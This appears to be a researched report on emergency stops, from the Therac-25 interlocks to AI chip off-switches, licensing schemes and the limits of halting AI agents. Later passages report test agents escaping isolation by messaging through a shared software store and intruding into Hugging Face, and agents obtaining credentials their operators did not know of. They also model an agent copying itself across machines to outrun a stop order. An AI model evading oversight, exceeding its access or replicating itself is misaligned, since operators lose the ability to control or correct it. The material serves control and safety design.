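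A mistake about whether a part fails safely can kill people. In July 2013 an engineer parked an oil train overnight on a slope above Lac-Mégantic in Quebec, held partly by hand brakes and partly by air brakes. As Perez recounts, a fire broke out in the lead locomotive, and firefighters cut off its fuel and electricity, as railway instructions directed. The shutdown left no locomotive running to supply the air brakes. As the air pressure leaked away, the hand brakes could not hold the train. It rolled into the town and derailed, and the fire and explosions killed 47 people.

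### The Therac-25 accidents

An interlock physically prevents an action unless certain conditions are met. It can prevent harm that happens too quickly for anyone to reach a stop button. The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, became the best-known example of the harm that can result when designers replace interlocks with software.

In *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, Leveson and Turner (1993) reconstructed the case from lawsuits and regulators' files. The machine treated shallow tumours with an electron beam and deeper ones with X-rays, which it made by firing an electron beam with about 100 times the usual current at a metal target. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path. If the strong beam came on while the turntable was in position for electron treatment, neither the target nor the filter that weakens the X-ray beam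 would be in the way.

The earlier Therac-20 guarded against this with independent circuits and mechanical interlocks. AECL decided not to duplicate all of them in the Therac-25 and relied more on software checks. The company installed eleven Therac-25 machines, five in the United States and six in Canada, and between June 1985 and January 1987 these machines gave six patients massive overdoses. A typical single treatment is about 200 rads (the rad is a unit of absorbed radiation).

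| Place and date | Estimated dose (rads) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Marietta, Georgia, June 1985 | 15,000–20,000 | Lost a breast and the use of an arm and shoulder |
| Hamilton, Ontario, July 1985 | 13,000–17,000 | Severe hip injury; died of cancer in November |
| Yakima, Washington, December 1985 | Unknown, probably much lower | Survived with scarring and minor disability |
| Tyler, Texas, March 1986 | 16,500–25,000 | Died of the overdose after five months |
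| Tyler, Texas, April 1986 | About 25,000 | Died of the overdose after three weeks |
| Yakima, Washington, January 1987 | 8,000–10,000 | Died in April from complications of the overdose |

The two accidents in Tyler happened in the same way:

1. The operator typed "x" for X-rays out of habit, although the patient needed electrons. The program began setting the machine's magnets for X-rays, which took about 8 seconds.
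2. The operator noticed the mistake, changed the entry to "e" and quickly confirmed the remaining settings.
3. The program looked for changes only while it was setting the first magnet, so it missed the correction and kept the X-ray settings for the beam.
4. Another part of the program read the corrected entry and moved the turntable to the electron position.
5. The screen showed "beam ready", and the operator switched the beam on.

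The machine then shut itself down with the message "Malfunction 54", which the manuals did not explain, but it had already delivered the overdose. Its radiation detectors could not measure a beam that intense, and in the March accident the screen showed a dose far below the prescribed one. The operator pressed the key for "proceed", as operators often had to, and the patient received a second burst. An emergency button would not have prevented the first burst, which took less than a second.

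The Therac-20 contained the same software error. At a training centre in Chicago, the physicist Frank Borger had noticed that a Therac-20 blew fuses, sometimes three times a week, whenever a new class of students began using it. After the Tyler accidents, he found that unusual editing on the console set off the same bug. Its protective circuits kept the beam from coming on, and nobody was hurt. This is strong evidence that the interlocks worked, since the same error killed people on the Therac-25, which lacked them.

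AECL's 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors. It put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 1 in 100 billion but gave no justification. After the Hamilton accident, the company suspected a faulty switch on the turntable but could not reproduce the fault. It redesigned the switch system and announced that safety had improved at least 100,000-fold. When a patient in Yakima developed a strange burn three months after the change, hospital staff cited that figure as a reason to rule out an overdose.

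In November 1985 Canada's radiation regulator asked AECL for an independent device to check the turntable's position. AECL did not add one until after the sixth accident, when the US Food and Drug Administration also demanded a hardware interlock on the turntable. Leveson and Turner report that the final changes included a circuit that detects an unsafe level of radiation and shuts off the beam after a single pulse. The circuit works whether the cause is a programming error or a broken part.

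Leveson and Turner advise engineers to keep standard hardware interlocks when they add computer control. They recommend treating all the software as one component and designing the system so that no single failure of that component can cause a catastrophe. But they consider "software error" a nearly useless explanation of the accidents, because AECL also investigated poorly, documented little and trusted its numbers too much. They also say designers can build protection against software errors into the software itself, so their analysis does not support the claim that only hardware can protect people.

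Engineers have not fully followed the advice. In 2017, Leveson found that software still often replaced hardware backups in medical devices, aircraft and nuclear plants, and often controlled the backups that remained.

### Hardware switches on personal devices

Some laptops have hardware cutoffs that help people who distrust the software on their own computers. The mute button in a video call is only a request to the calling program. On recent Apple laptops, closing the lid disconnects the microphone in hardware, and according to Apple, no software can reconnect it, not even software with full control of the kernel. Purism and Framework sell laptops with physical switches for the microphone and camera.

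These switches stop one kind of input. A spying program on a laptop with its microphone disconnected can still copy files and send recordings it made earlier. To stop the whole machine, a user can usually hold down the power button for several seconds, which forces the computer off without relying on the operating system. Summer Yue could also have unplugged the Mac mini, which has no battery.

A feature can look like a hardware control and still depend on software. On older MacBooks, Apple wired the camera's green light to come on whenever the image sensor was active. In 2013 Matthew Brocker and Stephen Checkoway of Johns Hopkins University reprogrammed the small processor inside the camera and recorded video with the light off. They could do this without changing the wiring because ordinary programs on the laptop could rewrite the code that controlled the sensor.

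### Two stops that fail together

Hardware fails too. Contactors weld shut, buttons corrode, and a stop that nobody has tested for years may no longer work. Hardware can also be badly designed. While looking for the cause of the Hamilton accident, AECL discovered that one broken connection could make the turntable's position ambiguous, and that the locking pin could extend when the turntable was far out of place.

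The usual remedy is to have more than one way to stop. Suppose a machine has a software stop that fails once in 100 demands and a hardware stop that fails once in 1,000. If the failures are independent, both fail together with probability

0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001, or once in 100,000 demands.

Now suppose that 5% of the hardware failures have a cause that also disables the software stop, such as a flood or a damaged cable that carries both signals. Engineers call this common-cause failure. The shared causes produce a joint failure every time they occur, and the other 95% of hardware failures coincide with a software failure only by chance:

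```
shared causes:  0.05 × 0.001        = 0.00005
coincidence:    0.95 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.0000095
total:                                0.0000595
```

Both stops now fail about once in 17,000 demands, six times as often as the independent calculation suggests. Even a small shared proportion has a large effect:

| Hardware failures that also disable the software stop | Both stops fail | Compared with independence |
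|---|---|---|
| None | Once in 100,000 demands | 1 time as often |
| 1% | Once in 50,000 | 2 times |
| 5% | Once in 17,000 | 6 times |
| 20% | Once in 4,800 | 21 times |

With 5% shared causes, making the software stop ten times more reliable would reduce the joint failure rate by only 14%, because most of the remaining risk comes from the shared causes. Halving the shared proportion would reduce the rate by 42%. A separate cable, power supply or sensor may therefore be a better use of money than better code. This is also why Leveson's observation about software-controlled backups is worrying. A hardware stop that waits for a command from the main computer shares many of its causes of failure with the software stop.

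### Programmable controllers and integrity levels

A separate computer might be independent enough to do as well as a relay. In the 1990s, IEC 60204-1 required the most direct kind of emergency stop, category 0, to use only hard-wired electromechanical components. Later editions dropped that rule. IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2016), the current edition of that standard, covers programmable electronic equipment and includes requirements for "safe torque off", in which a motor's electronic drive stops producing torque without a contactor having to open. ISO 13850 refers designers to standards for safety-related control systems, including programmable ones.

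The conditions come mainly from IEC 61508, the general standard for safety functions that depend on electronics or software. It defines four safety integrity levels, which apply to a complete safety function, such as "the motor stops when someone presses the button", rather than to a single part. Each level limits the probability of a dangerous failure each time the function is needed, if that is at most once a year, or the rate of dangerous failures per hour if the function is needed more often or constantly.

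| Level | Failures on demand | Failures in frequent or constant use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | One in 100,000 to 1 million hours |
| 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | One in 1 million to 10 million hours |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | One in 10 million to 100 million hours |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | One in 100 million to 1 billion hours |

Engineers can calculate these figures for parts that wear out at known rates, with an allowance for common causes of failure. They cannot do this for programming errors, which are present in every copy from the start. For software, IEC 61508 therefore prescribes methods of specification, design, testing and independent assessment, which become more demanding at higher levels. Leveson argues that nobody can assess the probability of a specific software flaw, and that in every software-related accident investigation or report Leveson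 knew of, someone had earlier used a risk calculation to argue that the accident could not happen.

A programmable safety controller usually has two or three processors that check one another, runs only a short safety program, and goes to its safe state if it detects a fault in itself. It is separate from the computer that runs the machine, so it has much of the relay circuit's independence and some of its simplicity, but people can rewrite its program.

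In 2017 investigators found malware, later named Triton, at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. According to Perez, its makers had built it to reprogram the controllers that were supposed to bring the plant to a safe state, and investigators found it only because it accidentally shut the plant down. Each controller had three processors that voted on every output. Voting protects against a broken processor but not against an intruder who loads the same malicious program into all three. The controllers also had a physical key switch to prevent reprogramming, but someone had left it in the position that allowed changes.

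The case for hardware therefore seems to rest on four properties: independence from the program, simplicity, safe failure and protection from rewriting. A relay circuit provides all four at low cost. A computer can have them too, if its designers keep it separate and small and its operators use its key to lock the program against changes. A hardware switch can lack them, as the MacBook's camera light did. A relay circuit is still easier to trust for a function as simple as cutting off a motor, because an inspector can check it without relying on anyone's assurances about code. A relay circuit for safely shutting down a reactor would also become hard to analyse, because the shutdown may require dozens of measurements and a set order of steps.

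### A simple controller behind a complex one

A program can also guard a machine without cutting its power. In the 1990s, Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed the Simplex architecture for machines that need a complex controller which nobody can fully verify. The complex controller normally runs the machine. The backup is a simple controller that engineers have verified, which can keep the machine safe, though perhaps less efficiently. A decision module checks many times a second whether the backup could still keep the machine safe, and gives it control before that becomes impossible.

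Suppose a learned model drives a vehicle towards a wall at 10 metres a second, and the simple controller can only brake, slowing the vehicle by 5 metres a second every second. Braking takes

10² ÷ (2 × 5) = 10 metres.

The decision module checks every tenth of a second. Before the next check, the model could drive the vehicle another metre and accelerate it to 10.2 metres a second. Braking from that speed would take 10.4 metres, so the simple controller has to take over once the wall is less than about 11.4 metres away. If the sensors, the brakes and the two simple programs work, the vehicle then stops in time whatever the model does, and nobody has to predict the model's behaviour or diagnose its fault.

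Sha gave the Boeing 777 as an example. Its main flight-control software was new and complex, and the plane had a backup based on the control rules of the older 747.

The basic form of Simplex is all software, so if its three programs share an operating system, a crash can disable all three. In 2009 Stanley Bak, Sha and colleagues proposed moving the simple controller and the decision module to separate hardware, for the same reason that two stop channels should not share a cable.

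Simplex also requires a way to calculate when the backup controller can still rescue the system. For a vehicle, this can be calculated from physics, using quantities such as braking distance. Nobody has an equivalent calculation for an AI agent with access to a mailbox, and no backup controller can recall a sent email. Such actions have to be checked before they are taken, as in Khan's gate.

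## Off switches built into AI chips and data centres

Several researchers have proposed building a stop into the data-centre chips that run AI models, out of reach of the models' code. A model's computation passes through these chips, just as all of a motor's current passes through its contactors, which stop the motor when they open. Most of the computation takes place on accelerators, chips such as Nvidia's GPUs that do many calculations at once. Ordinary processors prepare the work and run an agent's tools.

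### A separate processor that can pause the model

On an ordinary server, the hypervisor and the programs it supervises take turns on the same processor cores. *Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) proposes running the AI model and the hypervisor on separate, dedicated cores, with no wire connecting the model's cores to the hypervisor's memory.

Other wires let a hypervisor core pause a model core, read and change its memory, run it one instruction at a time, or power it down. The hypervisor doesn't need a timer interrupt to regain control, because the model never runs on a hypervisor core.

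A model core also has no direct connection to the network, the disks or the accelerators. It writes each request into a shared area of memory and signals a hypervisor core, which inspects the request and carries it out if acceptable. The wiring therefore forces every request through a hypervisor core, a property called complete mediation. The hypervisor core limits how often it accepts these signals, so a flood of them cannot tie it up.

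Guillotine has six isolation levels:

| Level | Effect on the model |
|---|---|
| 1. Standard | It works normally through the supervised channels |
| 2. Probation | The hypervisor restricts some inputs or outputs, or records more of them |
| 3. Severed | It loses every channel, but its cores stay on so that people can examine them |
| 4. Offline | All cores lose power, and switches disconnect the network and power cables |
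| 5. Decapitation | The system damages the cables, so someone has to replace them before a restart |
| 6. Immolation | Fire, flooding or an electromagnetic pulse destroys the equipment |

At level 3, the model's code may keep running but can no longer send anything out. A calculation that an accelerator has already begun might still finish. Level 4 stops the computation too, but erases the working memory that investigators might want to read.

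### Three votes to tighten, five to relax

Seven administrators control the level from a separate console. Any three can move the system to a stricter level, but relaxing it takes five. If each administrator answers an emergency call 80% of the time, independently of the others, at least three will answer in 99.5% of emergencies and at least five in 85%.

If three administrators stop the model and stand by their decision, the other four cannot release it, because release takes five. But three mistaken or dishonest administrators can also shut down a healthy system and keep it down.

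The hypervisor software can tighten the level by itself but cannot relax it. If it detects an error in its own operation, it restarts the machine at level 4. It is also meant to act on alarms from a misbehaviour detector, which Mickens and colleagues treat as a separate problem. An automatic stop therefore depends on a detector that somebody still has to design, though three people can vote for a stop without one.

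Voting takes time, and the console may fail, so the console and the hypervisor cores also exchange regular signals called heartbeats. If either side misses one, the system goes offline. This dead-man's switch means that a broken cable between the console and the machine stops the model. Like a watchdog's signal, the heartbeats would continue while the model misbehaved.

Guillotine would need new processors and exists only as a design. Pausing a core over a dedicated wire should be nearly instantaneous, but Mickens and colleagues don't give any stopping times or the heartbeat interval.

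### A licence that runs out

Guillotine assumes that the people who run the machine want to be able to stop it. Governments also worry about chips held by smugglers, thieves or owners who refuse to stop. A stop signal is of little use then, because whoever holds the chips can block the signal. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) concludes that the only reliable remote off switch is permission that expires unless someone renews it.

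The most detailed circuit for this comes from Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*. It scatters thousands of small security blocks across an accelerator. Each block has its own allowance, which it renews as follows:

1. The block generates a random number that it has never used before.
2. The chip's owner sends the number to an authoriser, such as a regulator.
3. The authoriser signs a licence that is valid only for that number.
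4. The block checks the signature and adds the licensed amount to its allowance.

The rest of the logic is short:

```
when the chip powers on:
    allowance = 0

before each operation:
    if allowance is 0: refuse
    allowance = allowance - 1
    perform the operation
```

This is an outside monitor's step counter, built as a circuit. Each block also does a minor but essential job, such as part of an addition or the routing of data. When its allowance runs out, the block stops doing that job, and the chip can no longer compute correctly.

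The blocks take up little room. Petrie estimates that each needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, mostly for checking signatures, and compares 10,000 of them with Nvidia's H100, an accelerator from 2022:

10,000 × 40,000 = 400 million transistors, and 400 million ÷ 80 billion = 0.5%.

Nvidia's later Blackwell GPU has 208 billion transistors, so the same blocks would take up about 0.2% of it. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, doubts that 40,000 transistors would be enough once designers add protection against tampering. If each block needed ten times as many, the blocks would take up 5% of an H100 or 2% of a Blackwell GPU. Chip makers would notice losing that share of the chip, but it would not make the design impossible.

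### How long a chip runs after the decision to stop it

After an authoriser decides to stop a chip, the chip keeps working until it has used up its allowance. In one calculation, Petrie assumes two licences a day, each covering about 12 hours of work. If the authoriser decides just after issuing a licence, the chip can run for another 12 hours at full speed. If the decision comes at a random moment, and the chip renews only when its allowance runs out, it can run for another 6 hours on average.

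The allowance is measured in operations, so a chip running at a quarter of its normal speed would take four times as long to use it up. The authoriser can be sure how much more work the chip will do, but not when it will finish. Guaranteeing a stop within a set number of hours would also require a clock inside the chip.

Short licences allow a chip to be stopped sooner, but they also make accidental shutdowns more likely, because a block cannot distinguish a refused licence from a broken network connection. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, so that people have time to restore communications. However, chips that must always be able to survive a three-day outage must always hold at least three days' allowance, so they will run for at least three days after any decision to stop them.

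A faster method is for someone at the site to cut the power, which stops the chip at once. The allowance returns to zero whenever the chip powers on, so the chip can't do anything without a new licence, which the authoriser can withhold.

### Licensing through a firmware update

The embedded blocks would require new chips. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes an earlier design that needs only new firmware, the basic software inside a device. It is a form of offline licensing, in which the chip can check a licence without a network connection. Other researchers had proposed the general idea before.

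Each licence names one chip and a number of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a processor's work. When the chip has used them up, it halts and looks for another licence. The example licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles. On Nvidia's older A100, which runs at 1.41 billion cycles a second, that would last

10¹⁵ ÷ (1.41 × 10⁹) ≈ 709,000 seconds, or about 8 days.

The chip could store several licences to avoid interruptions, and each would add another 8 days to the worst-case delay.

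An off switch added through a firmware update could be introduced quickly. Petrie estimated in 2024 that a chip maker could build a proof of concept in three months and deploy the system within a year, including on chips already sold. Nvidia's public documents suggest that the H100 already has the necessary features, because it runs only firmware signed by the manufacturer and blocks a return to older versions. But owners would have to install the update, and existing chips are less protected against physical tampering than chips with thousands of separate blocks would be.

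A chip without a valid licence can be made to slow down rather than stop completely. Ansari describes a proposal from RAND, a US research organisation, in which an unlicensed chip would run at 1% of its normal performance. Intel has sold a similar product that lets customers pay to unlock features already present in a processor.

### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

A licence permits or forbids all use of a chip. Petrie and colleagues want finer rules that rival governments can trust. Their proposal, flexHEG, puts each accelerator in a sealed case with a second chip, called a guarantee processor, which can keep verifiable records of what the accelerator does and, if its owners or governments choose, enforce rules on its use. The guarantee processor's design would be public so that anyone could check it for hidden functions.

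Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe a strong version in which the guarantee processor controls an interlock that all data and instructions must pass through to reach the accelerator. The interlock can block them without the accelerator's cooperation, and it can also encrypt outgoing data. They estimate that encrypting all the traffic on an H100's fast links to other accelerators would take about 3% of the chip's computing power.

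How quickly this system could stop a computation depends on the rule. If the rule limits how much computation may go into training one model, the guarantee processor can keep count and block the operation that would exceed the limit. If the decision depends on something outside the chip, such as a failed safety audit, the stop has to wait for a licence to expire. Petrie and colleagues also suggest that every chip should stop working unless it installs regular firmware updates, for example every three months. A new rule could then take three months to reach the last chip, though the interval would be adjustable.

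The sealed case has a separate stop. If sensors detect tampering, they erase the secret keys and can permanently disable the accelerator. This mechanism would be independent of the guarantee processor, so that nobody could trigger it remotely. Petrie and Aarne also discuss a keep-alive signal, in which each accelerator regularly reports that it is working normally. Inspectors investigate any accelerator that stops reporting, but the signal itself does not halt anything.

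### Stopping an owner and stopping a workload

Licensing schemes are meant to keep chips from people who should not have them, but an operator's stop command has to halt one misbehaving program on a chip the operator is authorised to use. Ma and Forzani (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, point out that licensing fails when an honest owner's AI does something the owner did not intend.

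Suppose a company has 1,000 licensed accelerators, and one of its agents starts deleting customer records. The regulator could refuse the next licence, but the current one might last for days, and the deletions would be over in minutes. When the current licence expired, all 1,000 chips would halt. Even a switch that immediately halted a single chip would be crude, because a large model may be spread over eight chips that serve hundreds of people at the same time, and halting one would end all their conversations.

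The switch would also leave the agent's tools running, since they usually run on ordinary processors, perhaps in another building.

Ma and Forzani propose slowing the model down instead. A language model spends much of its time moving data between memory and the circuits that calculate, so they add small circuits that restrict the chip's fast internal memory. In simulations of an A100, cutting one memory resource to an eighth of its normal level reduced a language model's speed by up to 80%. Six programs unrelated to language models mostly slowed far less.

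The reduction took full effect within 5,000 to 80,000 clock cycles, which is 4 to 57 microseconds on an A100. (The paper gives 50 milliseconds for the longer time, which does not match its own clock rate.) The model has not stopped in any of the usual senses, because at a fifth of its speed it will still send the email, only later. The circuits also respond to the kind of calculation, not its purpose, so a misbehaving agent and a well-behaved one that share a model on the same chip would both slow down.

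### How near the designs are to use

Ansari reviewed the literature on 20 ways of governing AI through its hardware and rated each on a four-step scale: deployable now, near-term, requiring research and development, and speculative. Ansari rated off switches inside chips as requiring research and development, meaning they are technically plausible but have no working prototype. Switches that a government could use remotely get the same technical rating, but Ansari considers them politically speculative. Ansari based the ratings on published accounts, not new tests, and followed the more cautious source where sources disagreed.

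Cutting off a customer's access to computers rented in a data centre is already a widely used method. The cloud provider that rents them out can suspend the customer's account or refuse access to accelerators. It also runs the hypervisor, so it can shut down one customer's virtual machines while leaving other customers' machines running. It can't do this to computers that a company owns itself, and a customer it turns away may find another provider.

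| Method | What it would halt | Delay after the decision | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guillotine | One model and its machine | Time to collect three votes, or to notice a lost heartbeat | Design only; needs new processors |
| Embedded off-switch | All work on a chip | Until the allowance is used up, perhaps hours or days | Design only; needs new chips |
| Firmware licensing | All work on a chip | About 8 days in the example, more with stored licences | Design only; some existing chips might support it |
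| flexHEG | Work that breaks a rule, or all unlicensed work | None for a rule the chip can check; otherwise until the licence expires | Needs research and development |
| Throttling | Nothing; it slows language models | Microseconds | Simulated |
| Cloud provider's controls | One customer's machines | Depends on how quickly the provider acts | In use |

Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop built-in off switches, which would then take another 4 years to spread widely. If the companies had started in April 2026, when Ansari's paper came out, the switches would be widespread between late 2031 and early 2034.

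Petrie and Aarne reach a similar range using a different method. They allow 1 to 4 years to change the leading designs and 2.7 to 3.9 years for new chips to replace old ones in the most advanced AI work, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. Both estimates depend on rough guesses about engineering time. Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEG to be ready for large data centres by 2027, so they also examined add-on parts for finished accelerators.

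Even the shorter estimates are long for a field where a new generation of models appears every few months. The rules also have to apply where the chips are made. A few companies now make all the most advanced chips, and Ansari warns that governments will find it harder to require off switches if production spreads.

### Nvidia's objection and who would hold the switch

Nvidia, which would have to build most of these switches, opposes them. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the company over an alleged backdoor, or hidden means of access, in the H20, an AI chip made for the Chinese market. MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) reports that Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, responded in August by denying that its GPUs contained kill switches, spyware or backdoors. Reber's post for Nvidia, *No Backdoors.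 No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, also argued that GPUs should never have them.

According to CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips*, Reber used the Clipper Chip as a warning. The US government promoted this encryption chip, which had built-in access for investigators, in the 1990s and abandoned it after researchers found flaws and the public objected. Nvidia has a commercial interest, since foreign customers may avoid chips that Washington can turn off. But the security argument does not depend on that interest, because a switch that can halt every accelerator in a country is an obvious target for that country's enemies.

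The licensing designs address part of this problem. They contain no "off" command that an intruder could send, and the chip needs only a public key, so it holds no secret worth stealing. Petrie also recommends requiring several independent parties to cooperate to sign a licence, and using different keys for different batches of chips. These measures would limit the damage from one stolen or lost key. But if an attack or accident disabled the whole licensing service for longer than the chips' allowances lasted, every chip that depended on it would halt.

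In its post, NVIDIA objects in particular to switches that work without the user's knowledge and consent. An owner who has to fetch licences would know about the switch. Consent is harder to get, especially between countries. Ansari expects states that import chips to resist a system that lets the exporting country disable those chips.

One response is to divide the authority to issue licences. Suppose five governments can sign them:

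| Signatures needed to run a chip | Governments that must refuse in order to stop it |
|---|---|
| Any one | All five |
| Any three | Three |
| All five | Any one |

The first rule protects owners from a hostile government but makes a stop nearly impossible, while the last gives every government a veto over everyone's chips. Petrie and colleagues discuss all three kinds of arrangement. No such system exists, and Ansari rates shared control of training runs as speculative.

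Petrie and colleagues also propose a baseline ruleset, a list of uses that the chip would still allow without a licence. It might include small groups of chips and particular models that authorities have approved as safe. This would keep a dispute between governments from shutting down ordinary services. It would also weaken the off switch, because withholding a licence would not halt anything on the list. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that permanent approval is risky, because people may discover what a model can do long after its release.

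### Stops that happen by mistake

A large number of independent blocks makes a switch hard to defeat, but it also provides more parts that can stop a healthy chip. Suppose each block has a one-in-a-million chance per year of wrongly refusing to work:

```
one chip with 10,000 blocks:   10,000 × 0.000001 = 0.01 false stops a year
a training run on 10,000 chips: 10,000 × 0.01    = 100 false stops a year
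```

That is about two interruptions a week. Large training runs could recover from these interruptions because they already save their progress regularly in case chips fail for other reasons. A hospital or an air-traffic system might not, and NVIDIA lists medical scanners and air-traffic radar among the uses of its GPUs. The licensing designs are for data-centre accelerators, which run some of these services but far from all.

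Petrie argues that designers can keep faulty blocks rare with the methods they already use for a chip's other components. Petrie and Aarne include infrequent false alarms among flexHEG's design goals but don't give a target rate. Engineers worry more about faults with a shared cause than about scattered ones, because an error in the design of the blocks, or in the software that issues licences, could halt a whole generation of chips on the same day.

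Whether a false stop does harm depends on what the chips are doing. ISO's emergency-stop standard requires a safe stop, but none of these chip designs guarantees one. They stop the computation, and whoever runs the service has to make sure that this leaves it in a safe state.

### Chips already in use

A switch built into new hardware does not affect the accelerators already in data centres. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that governments do not need to cover every chip, because if all new accelerators have the mechanism, the share of computing power outside the system will fall as the new ones spread.

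The growth of the industry makes this plausible. Petrie cites an estimate that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips doubles every 10 months. If that continued and every new chip had a switch, the older chips would provide half of the total after 10 months, a quarter after 20 and about 6% after 40. These periods start when the new chips go on sale, after years of development. If growth slowed, the older chips' share would fall more slowly.

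A falling share matters for the largest training runs, which need tens of thousands of the best chips. Petrie and colleagues accept that flexHEG could govern only these runs. FlexHEG does not help much with a single misbehaving agent, which may use a small model on an old accelerator or an ordinary laptop. The operator of such an agent has to rely on the host's own controls.

### What the US bills would require

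The chip-security bills now before the US Congress deal with smuggling and exports. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require a way to verify where advanced AI chips are. Their location could be verified through inspections, company statements or signals from the chips themselves.

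The time a chip takes to answer a trusted server gives a rough location, because signals cannot travel faster than light. A chip that answers within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Ansari rates software for this as near-term and cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than a million dollars over several years.

Location checks could become part of a mechanism for stopping chips. Petrie and colleagues describe chips that restrict themselves when they cannot confirm, by contacting a server, that they are in a permitted place. Whoever ran the servers could then disable a chip by not answering its requests. They suggest making the requests anonymous and letting chips use servers in several countries, so that no government could single out one owner.

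The industry disagrees about whether even location checks would work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsors the act, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could implement them. Newsroom America also reported that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

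The chairman of the Senate Banking Committee agreed to attach three export-control bills to the annual defence bill on 3 December, the day Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified before the committee. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes the main one, the AI Overwatch Act, which would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (IANS, 2026) reports that the act's sponsor, Senator Jim Banks, was still urging the Senate to pass the package a few days after the hearing. *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that bipartisan criticism of Huang had sped up the package by 9 December, but it was not yet law.

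## What an enforced stop does not settle

A stop switch that always works guarantees only that the program executes no further instructions once an operator uses it, which is one of the four meanings of "stopped". The program may already have started jobs on other companies' machines, copies of it may be running elsewhere, and its absence may hurt people who depend on it. Someone also has to notice the trouble in time and have the authority to use the switch.

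### Work that outlives the program

Take an agent that asks a mail server to delete 3,000 messages. It submits all the requests almost at once, and the server carries out 20 a second. The operator notices after half a minute and kills the agent:

```
deleted before the stop:      30 × 20     = 600
still in the server's queue:  3,000 − 600 = 2,400
time to finish the queue:     2,400 ÷ 20  = 120 seconds
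```

Suppose an agent queues 3,000 messages for deletion on a mail server and is stopped after the first 600 are deleted. The server will still delete the other 2,400 over the next two minutes unless someone with access to its queue cancels the deletions. Recovering the first 600 depends on whether the server keeps deleted mail.

No switch on the agent's side can reverse effects such as sent messages, payments, orders and altered records, which Perez calls the "blind spot of stop". A clean shutdown would also require finding and cancelling every task the agent has scheduled on other machines.

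Perez proposes that the law require a delay before some actions become irreversible. A bank would hold a transfer before settling it, or a mail service would keep deleted messages recoverable. The delay helps only if someone notices the mistake in time. It also slows legitimate work, so Perez would limit it to actions whose possible harm justifies the wait, with exceptions where delay is dangerous. For essential records, Perez recommends keeping copies that the agent can't reach.

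### Finding the right switch and its owner

Perez lists six places where someone could halt a running agent. Different organisations usually control these places, and something can carry on after a halt at any one of them.

| Where to stop it | Who usually controls this | What can carry on |
|---|---|---|
| The model's output | Model provider | Instructions the model has already issued |
| Connections to tools and services | Company using the agent | The agent's program, which may retry or use another tool |
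| The server running the agent's program | That company or its cloud provider | The same program, restarted elsewhere |
| The servers running the model | Model provider | The agent's program and the tools it has already called |
| The chips | Chip maker or regulator | Chips that people already have |
| The electricity supply | Utility or data centre | Effects on other systems |

Someone ordering a stop has to match the incident to one or more of these places. Feldgoise and colleagues suggest asking where the incident comes from, which intervention would halt it with the least disruption, who controls that intervention and how to reach them, and how to verify that it worked. If a criminal is misusing a commercial model, the provider can cut off that customer's access, or a network operator can block the customer's internet address. Either measure avoids the disruption to other customers that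 disconnecting a whole data centre would cause.

Summer Yue could answer all four questions within minutes. The deletions came from a Mac mini that Yue owned and could walk to, killing one program was enough to stop them, and the screen would show whether that had worked.

Hugging Face had much less information when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026. Perez recounts that OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities with reduced safeguards, using about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. The agents found a way to communicate through a shared store of software components and exchanged more than 70,000 messages. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion four days before OpenAI traced it to these agents, so during the intrusion Hugging Face would not have known which company to ask to switch them off.

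Perez notes that the agents' message channel was a seventh place to intervene, which the list of six leaves out.

Some products offer narrower switches. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, the software company Salesforce sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that can halt a single request, session or agent, or everything under one company's account. It blocks the credentials (passwords and digital keys) the agent needs. Salesforce says the block holds even if the agent tries to evade it. But an operator can block only the credentials it knows about, and agents under test have obtained others without their operators' knowledge.

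Even when everyone knows which switches to use, the owners of those switches may not cooperate. Perez gives the example of the Conficker worm, malicious software that began spreading in 2008. Antivirus companies, internet providers and the registries that manage web addresses worked together to contain it, but one participant recalled that the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do".

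### Copies on other machines

An agent that relies on a commercial model can move its program to another computer, but the model's provider can still cut it off. If the agent also has a copy of the model's weights, it no longer needs the provider.

Suppose such an agent takes six hours to set up a working copy on a new machine, and each copy then does the same. If the authorities take two days to obtain and carry out a stop order, the number of copies by then is

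2^(48 ÷ 6) = 2⁸ = 256.

An order that names one building could leave most copies running. The calculation assumes that each copy always finds another suitable machine, which is hard for the largest models because each needs several accelerators. But running a model takes far less computing power than training it. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from Brown University, points out that the places able to run a dangerous system are therefore smaller, more numerous and harder to see than those able to produce it.

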